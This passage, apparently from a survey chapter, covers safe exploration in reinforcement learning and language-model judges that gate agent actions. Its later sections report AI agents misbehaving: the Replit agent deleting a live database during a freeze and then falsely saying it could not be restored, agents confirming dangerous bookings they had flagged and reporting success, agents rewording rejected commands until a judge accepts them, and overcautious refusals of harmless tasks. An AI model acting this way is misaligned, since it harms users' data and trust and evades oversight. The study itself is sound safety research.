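*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes prior knowledge as a set of possible models. With a simulator, the set contains every model whose predictions differ from the simulator's by at most a stated amount. With recorded data, it contains every model that fits the recordings closely enough. The designer then trains a cautious policy, called the prior policy, that keeps the expected cost within a budget d for every model in the set.

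Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learner try its own actions as long as the prior policy could still take over without exceeding the budget. To check this, it estimates the cost of taking action a in state s and following the prior policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵏ (c + λσ) ]

Here c is the predicted cost of each step, σ is the learned model's uncertainty about the result, γ is the discount factor and λ sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. With a large enough λ, Q is at least as high as the cost in the worst plausible model, and the learner doesn't have to search for that model. The learner may take its own action at step t only if

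cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 10 and a discounted cost so far of 4, and γᵗ is 0.8. The learner proposes steering through a narrow gap. The model predicts a cost of 3 if the prior policy takes over afterward, its discounted uncertainties add up to 1.5, and λ is 2. Q is then 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6, and the total is 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8, which is within the budget, so the car may enter the gap. If the predicted cost were the same but the uncertainties added up to 3, Q would be 9 and the total 11.2, so the prior policy would act instead. More data about similar gaps could lower the uncertainty enough to permit the maneuver later.

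### Planning up to the point of switching

SOOPER trains its own policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. Any action that would trigger the switch ends the simulated run, and the learner receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. For example, a plan that earns 20 before triggering the switch, plus an estimated 15 from the prior policy, totals 35. The learner would prefer a plan that earns 40 without triggering the switch.

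This teaches the learner to rely less on the prior policy. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner got no signal that its plans were triggering the switch, and it kept incurring high costs. The planner also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so SOOPER explores while it pursues reward, whereas ActSafe explores first.

Two theorems support the method. The first states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run. The second limits the cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost over N runs compared with the best safe policy. It grows at most in proportion to

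Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the environment. The average loss per run is sure to shrink only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. This holds for the Gaussian kernel but not for many rougher ones.

Both theorems assume normally distributed noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm and a well-calibrated model. They also assume that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget.

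The λ in the first theorem is very large. With four state variables, γ = 0.99, a highest cost of 1 per step, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.01, it is 59,400. An uncertainty of 0.0001 would add about 6 to the cost of a step, so the learner would hardly ever act on its own. Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ in one simulated task. Higher values kept the cost within the limit with little loss of performance, while lower values earned more reward.

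### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The researchers tested SOOPER with an inaccurate simulator by training the prior policies in one simulated environment and continuing the learning in another with different dynamics. For example, they changed the length of a pole, the friction under a walking robot or the strength of its motors. During the first stage, they varied these properties at random and added a penalty wherever the variations led to different predictions, which made the prior policies cautious.

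SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks, and performed about as well as or better than every other algorithm that met the limit. It also met the limit in a further task where it saw only small grayscale images.

The prior policy helped the learner learn as well as stay safe. In one test, the goal was half as wide as the one used to train the prior policy. A learner that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 runs, even when it could fall back on the prior policy. Another version started from the prior policy but used a simple braking routine as its backup. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

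The researchers also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. In five runs with different random seeds, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward. It also learned safely with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. The researchers recorded those steps by running the simulator policy, so the data depended on an earlier source of safe behavior.

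These tests included substantial errors in the dynamics. One simulated car, for example, learned its prior policy in a model without the forces between tires and ground. But all the prior policies were cautious enough for the environments where the researchers used them, and no hazard was missing from the simulator in any of the tests.

Suppose a fourth tire, missing from the simulator, had been directly on the prior policy's route. The learned model would have no basis for predicting a cost there, and switching to the prior policy would send the car into the tire. A small race car could survive the collision and learn to avoid that spot, but a car with passengers might not survive.

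### Staying within recorded or known safe behavior

When no simulator is available, a learner can study recordings without acting, which is called offline learning. The recordings leave out many of the states it may meet later. Yang, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation*, attribute this to the endless combinations of conditions that affect reward and conditions that affect safety. A car's recordings may include every goal position and every obstacle position, but not this goal behind that obstacle. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, combine a safety value based on reachability with a correction for errors due to limited data. These corrections usually rely on new situations being similar to the data they were calculated from.

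Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, confine all training to a region already known to be safe. They start with a behavior policy that stays in this region but varies its actions enough to explore it. The policy can come from hand-written rules, an existing controller or recordings that contain no unsafe states, and it doesn't have to be good at the task. It collects all the data, so if it is safe, no unsafe state occurs during training.

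The difficulty is that the learner never sees a failure, so it may give an untried action a high value by mistake. Ordinary Q-learning would use that value, because it assumes that the learner will take whichever next action looks best. Safe-Support Q-Learning gives more weight to actions that the behavior policy often takes:

target = r + γλ ln( Σ b(a) · exp(Q(s′, a)/λ) )

Here b(a) is the behavior policy's probability of taking action a in the next state s′, slightly smoothed so it is never zero. A larger λ keeps the learner closer to the behavior policy. The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to b(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

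Suppose the behavior policy always brakes at a crater's rim, and smoothing changes its probabilities to 95% for braking and 5% for driving on. The learner values braking at 5 and, with no data on driving on, wrongly values it at 10. Ordinary Q-learning would use 10 as the value of the rim. With λ = 5, the new formula gives about 5.4, but the final policy would still drive on 12.5% of the time. With λ = 1, the value rises to 7.1 and the policy drives on 89% of the time. The method makes an untried action less attractive but doesn't forbid it, so the learner can still drive into the crater once it follows the final policy.

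The researchers first tested the method on *FrozenLake*, a 16-square game where the player must avoid holes in the ice. The method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning on data from the same behavior policy, and both ended up better than that policy. The game is an easy test of this danger because untried moves kept their starting value of 0, which is low when the only reward is positive. If every step had carried a penalty instead, a value of 0 would have made the untried moves look best.

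The method did well at balancing a pole on a cart when it had a good behavior policy. It was too conservative and performed poorly when the behavior policy was poorly estimated, while some other algorithms did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and performance.

Unrepresentative recordings can also make a policy less cautious than it should be. Suppose the recordings show vehicles crossing a frozen lake every day in January without an accident. A policy trained on them will treat the lake as safe and may cross it in April too. Removing unsafe recordings would not prevent this, because all the recorded crossings were safe.

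### Certifying an action by analogy

If a designer knows that two situations work in the same way, a learner can test one to learn about the other. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practices on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings.

The Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) algorithm needs two pieces of prior knowledge about each pair of situations. The first is a map between their results, which matches moving forward on the low rope with moving forward on the high one. The second is a limit Δ on how much the probabilities of matching results can differ. If Δ is 0, a test on the low rope is as informative as one on the high rope.

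The learner also needs to know a minimum probability τ for every possible result of an action. Without this, no number of harmless trials could rule out a fall. Suppose τ is 5% and Δ is 1.25%. If an action could cause a fall from the high rope, it would do so at least 5% of the time there, and at least 3.75% of the time on the low rope. The chance of taking 79 practice steps on the low rope without a fall would then be below 5%. After 79 such steps, the walker can conclude with 95% confidence that the action cannot cause a fall from the high rope.

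Much depends on τ. If a gust of wind knocks the walker off both ropes once in a thousand steps, 79 practice steps will probably not reveal the danger, but a thousand-step crossing will more likely than not end in a fall.

ASE starts with a safe set within which it can move freely. It makes an optimistic plan for reaching its goal and follows the plan if every state and action it might involve is in the safe set. If not, it practices actions that are already known to be safe and are analogous to the ones it still has to certify. An action joins the safe set only if the learner can also establish a safe way back. Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and makes only a limited number of clearly suboptimal choices. The proof requires, among other things, that every action on a way back has a close enough analogue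 in the current safe set.

Experiments with ASE used two simulated environments. The first was a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, where the agent had to jump between islands. Two actions were analogous if they were the same move from nearby cells. The second was a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, in which a bad jump could make a later fall unavoidable. In this game, two actions were analogous if they were the same move on the same type of surface.

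ASE and the other algorithms restricted to the safe set never entered an unsafe state, and ASE made far fewer suboptimal choices than the others. The unrestricted algorithms often entered unsafe states, even though they also received the analogies. R-max entered 5,016 unsafe states on average in the grid and 542 in the game, and epsilon-greedy entered 915 and 768. MBIE, which explores only where an optimistic plan leads, entered 85 and 83.

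The analogies in these tests were correct. If one patch of ice in the game had been more slippery than the rest, the learner would have used results from ordinary ice to certify a jump there as safe, and it might not have discovered the mistake until it fell.

### Learning from earlier machines

Data from a similar machine can also help when SafeOpt has difficulty crossing a hazard. In the earlier example, the learner could not reach action 9 because of a hazard between 6.5 and 7.5. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) fits one Gaussian process to both the new machine and an older one or a simulator. If the older machine did well at action 9, the learner may be able to certify that action as safe on the new machine without a chain of tests leading up to it.

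The result depends on how strongly the model correlates the two machines. Suppose the older machine scored 2 at action 9, with a noise variance of 0.01, and the safety threshold is 0. If the correlation is 0.95, the prediction for the new machine is 1.88 with a standard deviation of 0.33. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1.23, so the action counts as safe. If the correlation is 0.7, the lower bound is −0.05 and the action doesn't count as safe. The learner can estimate the correlation near its seed, where it has data from both machines, but the machines may behave alike there and differently at action 9. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the method needed less data than standard methods and explored several separate safe regions.

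Another approach learns the Gaussian process's expected function and kernel from data on earlier, related tasks, such as tuning the same robot under different conditions. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) do this in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Learning a prior from several tasks is called meta-learning.

A learned prior can easily be too confident. *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* reports this problem in existing methods and introduces F-PACOH, which keeps uncertainty high where the earlier tasks provided little data by pulling the learned prior toward an ordinary Gaussian process. Rothfuss and colleagues also use the earlier data to choose that process's length scale and variance. They look for settings that make the confidence intervals narrow while still reliably containing the measured values.

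In experiments on standard functions and a high-precision positioning machine, safe optimizers needed fewer tests with the learned priors and were no less safe. The approach assumes that the earlier tasks are representative of the new one, for example that all the tasks are random draws from the same source.

Under that assumption, the number of earlier tasks matters more than the number of readings from each. Suppose the intervals worked on ten earlier machines, with 1,000 readings from each. The readings from one machine are not independent evidence about another, so the sample size is ten, not 10,000. By the formula behind the rule of three, the intervals could still fail on up to 26% of similar machines. This limit doesn't apply if all ten machines were new and the next has a worn bearing that makes it shake violently at certain settings.

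### Starting with beliefs about probabilities

In a grid, a designer can express prior knowledge as imaginary experience. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) give each possible result of an action a starting count, and the agent adds 1 whenever that result occurs. The estimated probability of a result is its count divided by the total count. (The counts define a Dirichlet distribution.) The larger the starting counts, the more real experience it takes to change the estimates.

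The agent calculates the expected risk R of entering an unsafe state within a few steps and the variance V of that estimate. It may take an action only if

R + √(VC/(1 − C))

is at most a chosen limit, where C is the required confidence. If no action passes, the agent takes one with the lowest expected risk. C falls toward zero as the agent revisits a state, so uncertainty counts less and less in its decisions.

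The main test was a slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent had five actions. It moved as intended 96% of the time and otherwise slipped, with a 1% chance of each of the four other results. An uninformative prior set the chance of any particular slip at 20%, a cautious one at 6.25% and an accurate one at the true 1%. The table gives averages over ten agents.

| Prior | Risk limit | Attempts | Successful crossings | Falls |
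|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Cautious | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Cautious | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| None (ordinary Q-learning) | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With the same limit of 1%, agents with the accurate prior fell far more often than those with the cautious one. Under the accurate prior, the estimated risk of walking next to the edge was about 1% per step, so the agent often walked there, and the small risks added up. The cautious prior overestimated the risk, so the agent stayed one cell farther away. Lowering the limit to 0.33% reduced falls under the accurate prior to about one in 500 attempts, with more crossings than under the cautious prior.

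Exaggerating the risk can also backfire. When agents could also move diagonally, those with the cautious prior and a 1% limit crossed only 17.6 times in 500 attempts and still fell 14.5 times.

The uninformative prior did worst with the strict limit because every action near danger seemed too risky. In a cell near danger, one agent picked "stay" at random. Nothing bad happened, so staying then looked safer than the other actions. The agent kept choosing it until it slipped out of the cell, and never tried the moves that would have corrected its beliefs.

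A confident prior that underestimates the risk is more dangerous. Suppose the real chance of slipping over the edge from one cell is 10%, but the agent starts with the counts of the accurate prior, which add up to 100. After 100 moves from that cell and ten falls, it estimates the risk at only 5.5%. With the cautious prior, whose counts add up to 16, it would estimate 9.5%. Each combination of cell and action has its own counts, so the agent learns nothing about the bridge from slips on safe ground. If the designer knew that all the cells were equally slippery, the agent could pool the counts, as ASE does with analogous actions.

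### Which errors later data can correct safely

A learner can safely use data to correct a wrong prior if the error affects its observations before the error can do harm. The rover whose simulator underestimates wheel slip could detect the error on a small patch of the same sand next to firm ground. After the rover moved two meters on the patch, its wheels would have turned about 3.1 meters, while the simulator predicts at most 2.7 meters. The rover could then cancel the crossing.

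A learner that uses prior knowledge must be able to abandon it. In SOOPER's theory, the set of possible models can only shrink, so if the correct model isn't in the set at the start, it can never be added. A practical system also needs to check whether recent observations still fit its models, as Fisac and Akametalu's drone filter does, and to become more cautious if they don't.

Safe data can usually correct a prior that is too cautious, provided the learner can still collect it. If a simulator allows for 40% slip when the real figure is 10%, moving a few meters on the patch will narrow the range. The agent that kept choosing "stay" could not correct its prior because its risk limit ruled out the relevant tests.

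A hazard missing from the simulator is much harder to correct for. If a thin crust hides a pit in the sand, a rover may learn little about the pit by driving on the ground around it. Someone has to include the possibility of pits in the prior or give the rover a sensor that can detect them.

When a learner's recordings don't represent current conditions, its ability to recognize danger depends on whether it can observe what has changed. For example, a learner with recordings of a frozen lake in January can measure the air temperature in April, tell that the day is unlike any it has recorded, and stay off the ice. If it has only a camera, the ice may look just as it did in January. Even if the learner notices the change, a fallback policy trained on the same recordings may be no safer.

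A learner can detect a false analogy if it also makes wrong predictions about pairs of safe situations. The tightrope walker could practice on two low ropes and should not rely on the analogy for the high rope if the results differ by more than Δ allows. Even if the results match, the analogy could still be wrong about the wind between the buildings, because neither low rope is exposed to it.

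## Using language models to judge a proposed action

Many dangers that are missing from a learner's data are described in writing, such as accident reports, safety manuals and accounts of computer failures. A large language model trains on huge amounts of such text, so it starts with background knowledge, like the buyer who chooses the tiger book. In the example of the drone on a cable, flights within eight meters cannot show what happens when the cable goes taut. A language model can work this out without any flights if it is told that the drone is tied to a ten-meter cable.

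A language model's training text gives it a prior about which actions are usually dangerous. This prior can't establish whether a pit lies under a particular patch of sand, or whether a particular folder holds the only copy of somebody's data, so the model's input has to include those facts.

### Rating an action in context

The simplest method is to send a language model the task, the current situation, the proposed action and a set of safety rules. The model returns a verdict or a risk score, usually with a reason. If it rejects the action, the agent has to propose another or ask a person.

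Suppose an agent has to fix a program that stops because the disk is full. The agent finds a 40-gigabyte directory called old_results and proposes the command `rm -r old_results`, which deletes the directory and its contents without moving them to a trash folder.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) contains rules for a language model that judges an agent's commands. The rule on permanent deletion applies even if the deletion is only part of a longer command or runs on another machine. It does not apply to text that merely contains a delete command, such as a line in a notes file. A judge with this rule should flag an actual deletion but not the notes file, while a simple search for "rm" would flag both.

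The rule shows that the deletion is permanent, but not that it is harmful. The deletion is a sensible repair if the program can regenerate the results, but a disaster if a researcher moved the only copy of some survey data into the directory last week. The agent may have read about the move in an email ten steps earlier, but the judge needs to see that email too. Even a list of the directory's contents can mislead, because a network drive attached inside it looks like an ordinary folder, and the command would empty the drive as well.

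The wording of the task can also lead an agent to delete things. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sorts changes in wording that caused agents to do harm. In 31 cases (36%), the new wording asked for a tidy result, with phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version", and agents deleted or overwrote the originals.

Saved context can cause mistakes as well. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete one unimportant file without asking first. The agent then saves a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". A judge that relied on this note could approve deleting old_results because the user had given permission to delete a different file.

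### Predicting the outcome first

In a second method, the model predicts what an action will do before anyone judges it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The change fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the whole system.

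Their method gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, the last few steps and the agent's plan. It then works as follows:

1. The model predicts what the screen will show immediately after the action.
2. It describes the longer-term effects, including any obstacles that the agent could not undo.
3. It lists the safety rules that these outcomes would break and explains why.
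4. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score. The agent may choose only among actions whose score is at or below a threshold.
5. If no action passes, the model explains the risks, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of times.

The directory example shows why the second step matters. The model in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) receives the keystrokes, the visible screen and sometimes the session's history, and predicts exactly what a terminal will display. When `rm -r` succeeds, the terminal normally shows only a new prompt, so even a perfect prediction of the next screen would contain no sign of harm. The longer-term prediction has to include, for instance, that next month's report will fail because it reads files from old_results. The model can predict this only if its input has included the program that produces the report.

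This method can fail if the prediction is wrong, the rules don't cover the harm, or the agent responds badly to a correct warning. Chen and colleagues report safety above 97.6% on two benchmarks, but they class every attack in one of them, WASP, as a short-term risk, so that benchmark does little to test the longer-term predictions.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the predictions make agents safer. They ran four models on a set of digital tasks and on *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Each model worked without predictions, with predictions it could request, and with a gate that blocked actions predicted to be unsafe. The table gives scores out of 100 on the digital tasks.

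| Model | Safety, no predictions | Safety, with gate | Completion, no predictions | Completion, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four models safer here, but it used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In the household tasks, it raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered that share for the other three.

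Predictions helped less when they were optional. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in the household tasks, yet its share of safe successes was 22.0% when predictions were available and 27.5% when they were not. The predictions cannot have caused this difference, so other changes of about five points in these results may mean little.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing their content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. Some of the apparent benefit of the predictions therefore came from obstructing the agent, regardless of their content.

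They also tried running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment, so the gate used the action's real immediate result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with predictions, because agents still broke rules later in the run. Later risks are harder to predict. When seven models predicted risks in recorded runs, several detected a much smaller share of those beyond the first step. For example, the harm from deleting old_results might not appear until somebody needs the files.

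### Turning knowledge of objects into limits for a robot

A robot arm adjusts its movements many times a second, usually too often to consult a large language model each time. A semantic safety filter instead uses the model's knowledge to set limits, which a conventional controller enforces. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) describes a filter whose inputs are the object the robot is holding and a labeled 3D map of the scene. If the robot is holding a cup of water and there is a laptop on the table, the language model adds a rule against moving the cup above the laptop. A barrier function then corrects any movement that would break the rule.

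Suppose the cup must stay at least 0.1 meters to the side of the laptop. The barrier b is the horizontal distance between them minus 0.1 meters. At a distance of 0.3 meters, b is 0.2, and with α(b) = b the arm may approach the laptop at no more than 0.2 meters per second.

In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language model uses a fixed set of templates to convert a person's spoken or written instructions into constraints. A vision system locates the objects mentioned, and a filter changes the robot's planned movements as little as possible to satisfy the constraints.

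The language model may omit a danger or name one that no template can express. The vision system may mistake the laptop for a tray or put it in the wrong place. If the laptop is 15 centimeters closer to the cup than the map shows, the cup can pass over the laptop's edge while b stays positive, because the proof behind the filter covers only the position on the map.

### Hazard benchmarks for robots

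In early benchmarks, agents planned much better than they recognized danger. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested language-model agents in a simulated environment and concluded that they struggled to reject hazardous tasks. A better language model improved their plans but hardly changed their awareness of safety.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. It also generated written rules for robots and tested whether the rules helped. The second version, introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), has scenarios based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action,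 such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk.

The benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. On the text scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging what an action would do, which is more relevant for an agent considering an untried action. The top models scored about 74% on this task, while a model that always answered "no change" would have scored 38%.

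The models also recognized risks less accurately in video than in text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. When a robot's instructions stated its limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift, models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of the images. Jindal and colleagues got a lower rate than any of the major models by training a robotics model on 200 additional examples.

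ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer version released in July 2026, tests a model that controls a robot by calling other programs. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break the robot's limits, stopping in an emergency, rejecting tasks the robot probably cannot do, and asking for help when an instruction is unclear. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The new model stopped a humanoid robot when somebody approached and resumed work once the area was clear.

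IS-Bench remains difficult for 2026 models. When Zhao and colleagues tested the four models without predictions, the models completed 78–99% of the household tasks, but only 20–28% of runs were confirmed as both successful and safe. Excluding runs that could not be fully checked raises the second range only to 23–34%.

### Recognizing, noticing and declining

An agent can recognize a hazard when asked about it but fail to notice it while doing a task. It can also notice the hazard and carry on anyway. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests how agents answer questions about hazards separately from how they act, using 91 hazardous household scenes and instructions that do not mention safety.

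*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measures all three abilities in agents that operate a computer. In one task, an agent must book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page alone shows that the booking is dangerous, so the agent has to combine them before it confirms.

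The benchmark has 600 such scenarios, each in several versions. In a harmless version, the water is at 32 °C, and in a different version, the user's instruction states the danger in one sentence. Server records show whether the agent confirmed the harmful booking. The table covers the 450 scenarios in which the task leads the agent to both facts.

| Model and setting | Harm when facts are on separate pages | Harm when the user states the danger | Harmless tasks completed |
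|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high reasoning | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| Kimi-K3, maximum reasoning | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high reasoning | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low reasoning | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high reasoning | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

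Models were good at recognizing harmful tasks when the researchers showed them the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning turned on, they answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of harmless ones. But when they acted on the same pages, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, and they had answered "stop" to more than four fifths of those.

In many of these runs the agent had noticed the problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 stated the conflict in its written reasoning in 81% to 87% of the runs where it went on to cause harm. One agent, booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker, wrote "This is a potential safety issue", then confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the danger. In about 99% of its harmful runs without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never mentioned the fact about the person that made the action dangerous.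 These figures depend on language models that classified the text, and written reasoning may not show what determined the action.

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caused harm in 58% of runs when a warning was in an email on the screen, but in only 14% when the user's instruction quoted the same sentence from the email's author.

Asking the agent to reconsider just before it confirmed an action reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. When the decisive fact had been in an email several screens earlier, the agent answered "stop" in just 2% to 14% of harmful tasks. A separate judge of the command to delete old_results might do better if a program collected the relevant emails and put them in the judge's instructions.

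The most cautious models also refused or failed to finish many harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm but stopped before completing 21% of the harmless tasks. The near-perfect safety of GPT-6.1-sol with high reasoning is misleading because it ran out of steps or gave no valid action on 75% of them. Users who face frequent needless refusals may start approving every request or turn the judge off.

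### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. Those instructions ruled out the deletion, so the agent didn't have to predict its consequences to reject it. Afterward the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, and the company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

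The same command can be harmless on a test database and disastrous on a live one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. A language model judging the command could have made the same mistake if it wasn't told which database the command would affect.

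### Risk scores without a proof

A judge's risk scores are well calibrated if they match how often actions cause harm, so that about one in ten actions rated at 10% turn out to be harmful. Designers can check this for familiar kinds of action by comparing scores with results, but they have no results for unfamiliar kinds. Language models are also not guaranteed to become less confident about unfamiliar actions, unlike Gaussian processes with the usual kernels.

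Even an accurate judge gives many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose it flags 93% of harmful actions and 12% of harmless ones, roughly the rates in the SEAM test. Among 1,000 actions of which ten are harmful, it would flag about nine harmful actions and 119 harmless ones, so a flagged action would have only about a 7% chance of being harmful. In the benchmark, half of the tasks were harmful, so at the same rates a flagged task would have about an 89% chance of being harmful.

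Results from one setting may also not hold in another. *LEASH* (2026) uses language models to review a robot's tasks and each of its actions. The check on tasks performed clearly worse on a physical robot than in simulation, and the check on actions let through 13 unsafe actions proposed by Gemini 4 Argon.

A benchmark covers only a sample of cases, whereas a Lyapunov or barrier certificate covers every state in a region, provided its assumptions hold. Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm in 450 benchmark runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.7%. Those runs used only 150 different combinations of facts, so if runs with the same combination tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 2%. Neither figure applies to tasks unlike those in the benchmark.

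Repeated attempts weaken the protection further, as they did for the rover whose critic checked 100 shortcuts. An agent that rewords a rejected command until the judge accepts it can get a dangerous command approved, even if it isn't searching for the judge's mistakes.

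## Learning about danger from people and knowing when to ask

A safety critic usually needs examples of failures before it can predict them. A person can provide the same warnings without anyone getting hurt, by stopping a robot just before it hits something or by judging a picture of an imagined accident. Similarly, a driving instructor can use a second brake pedal to show a student that they approached too fast, without damage to the car.

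People have limited time, so the learner needs to learn a lot from each correction and recognize when it can act without help.

### A teacher for unfamiliar states

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) presents PI-SRL, an algorithm in which a teacher takes control whenever the learner reaches a state unlike any it remembers. The learner keeps a list of cases, each with a state, an action and an estimate of future reward. When it reaches a state, it measures the distance to the nearest case. If the distance is at most a threshold θ, the state counts as known and the learner uses that case's action. Otherwise the teacher acts until the learner is back in a known state.

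The learner starts with an empty list of cases and copies the teacher by adding one each time the teacher has to act. In a simulated parking task, the teacher made every decision at first but hardly any after 40 to 50 attempts. The learner then tries to improve by making small random changes to its actions. It keeps changes that turn out better than expected, but only from attempts that scored close to the best so far.

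When the teacher takes over in unfamiliar states, the learner also gets better data. The researchers recorded 600,000 cases from 100 flights by a helicopter's teacher, but a policy that copied them still crashed continually because small copying errors carried the helicopter into states the teacher had never visited. PI-SRL collects the teacher's actions in just those states, and its copy of the same teacher did not crash.

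The teachers in these experiments were safe but mediocre automatic controllers, so the results don't show how much work a person would have to do. The helicopter's teacher lost about 78,000 points per flight. With medium-sized random changes, the learner lost about 36,000 per flight over 5,000 flights and never crashed. Changes ten times as large reduced the loss to about 15,000 but caused some crashes. In the parking task, the setting that earned the most reward led to an average of 79 collisions in 500 attempts.

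The method treats known states as safe, which may be wrong. If θ is too large, the learner will treat an unfamiliar state as known and not call the teacher. Conditions can also change. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering, a policy that had parked safely kept hitting the wall, even with no exploration.

### A classifier that copies a person's interventions

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person decides which actions are dangerous. The person watches every action the learner proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the learner receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker is trained on records of the proposed actions and whether the person blocked them, so that it learns to make the same decisions. Once the Blocker does well on records kept out of its training, it replaces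 the person permanently.

The researchers tested this on three Atari games. Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The catastrophes to avoid were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and dying on the first level of *Road Runner*. Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

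In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the learner played well and caused no catastrophes. The *Pong* Blocker also prevented every catastrophe when used with other learners, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A learner that was penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, it kept causing them because of forgetting, the same problem that fear models address, so the Blocker has to stay on after training.

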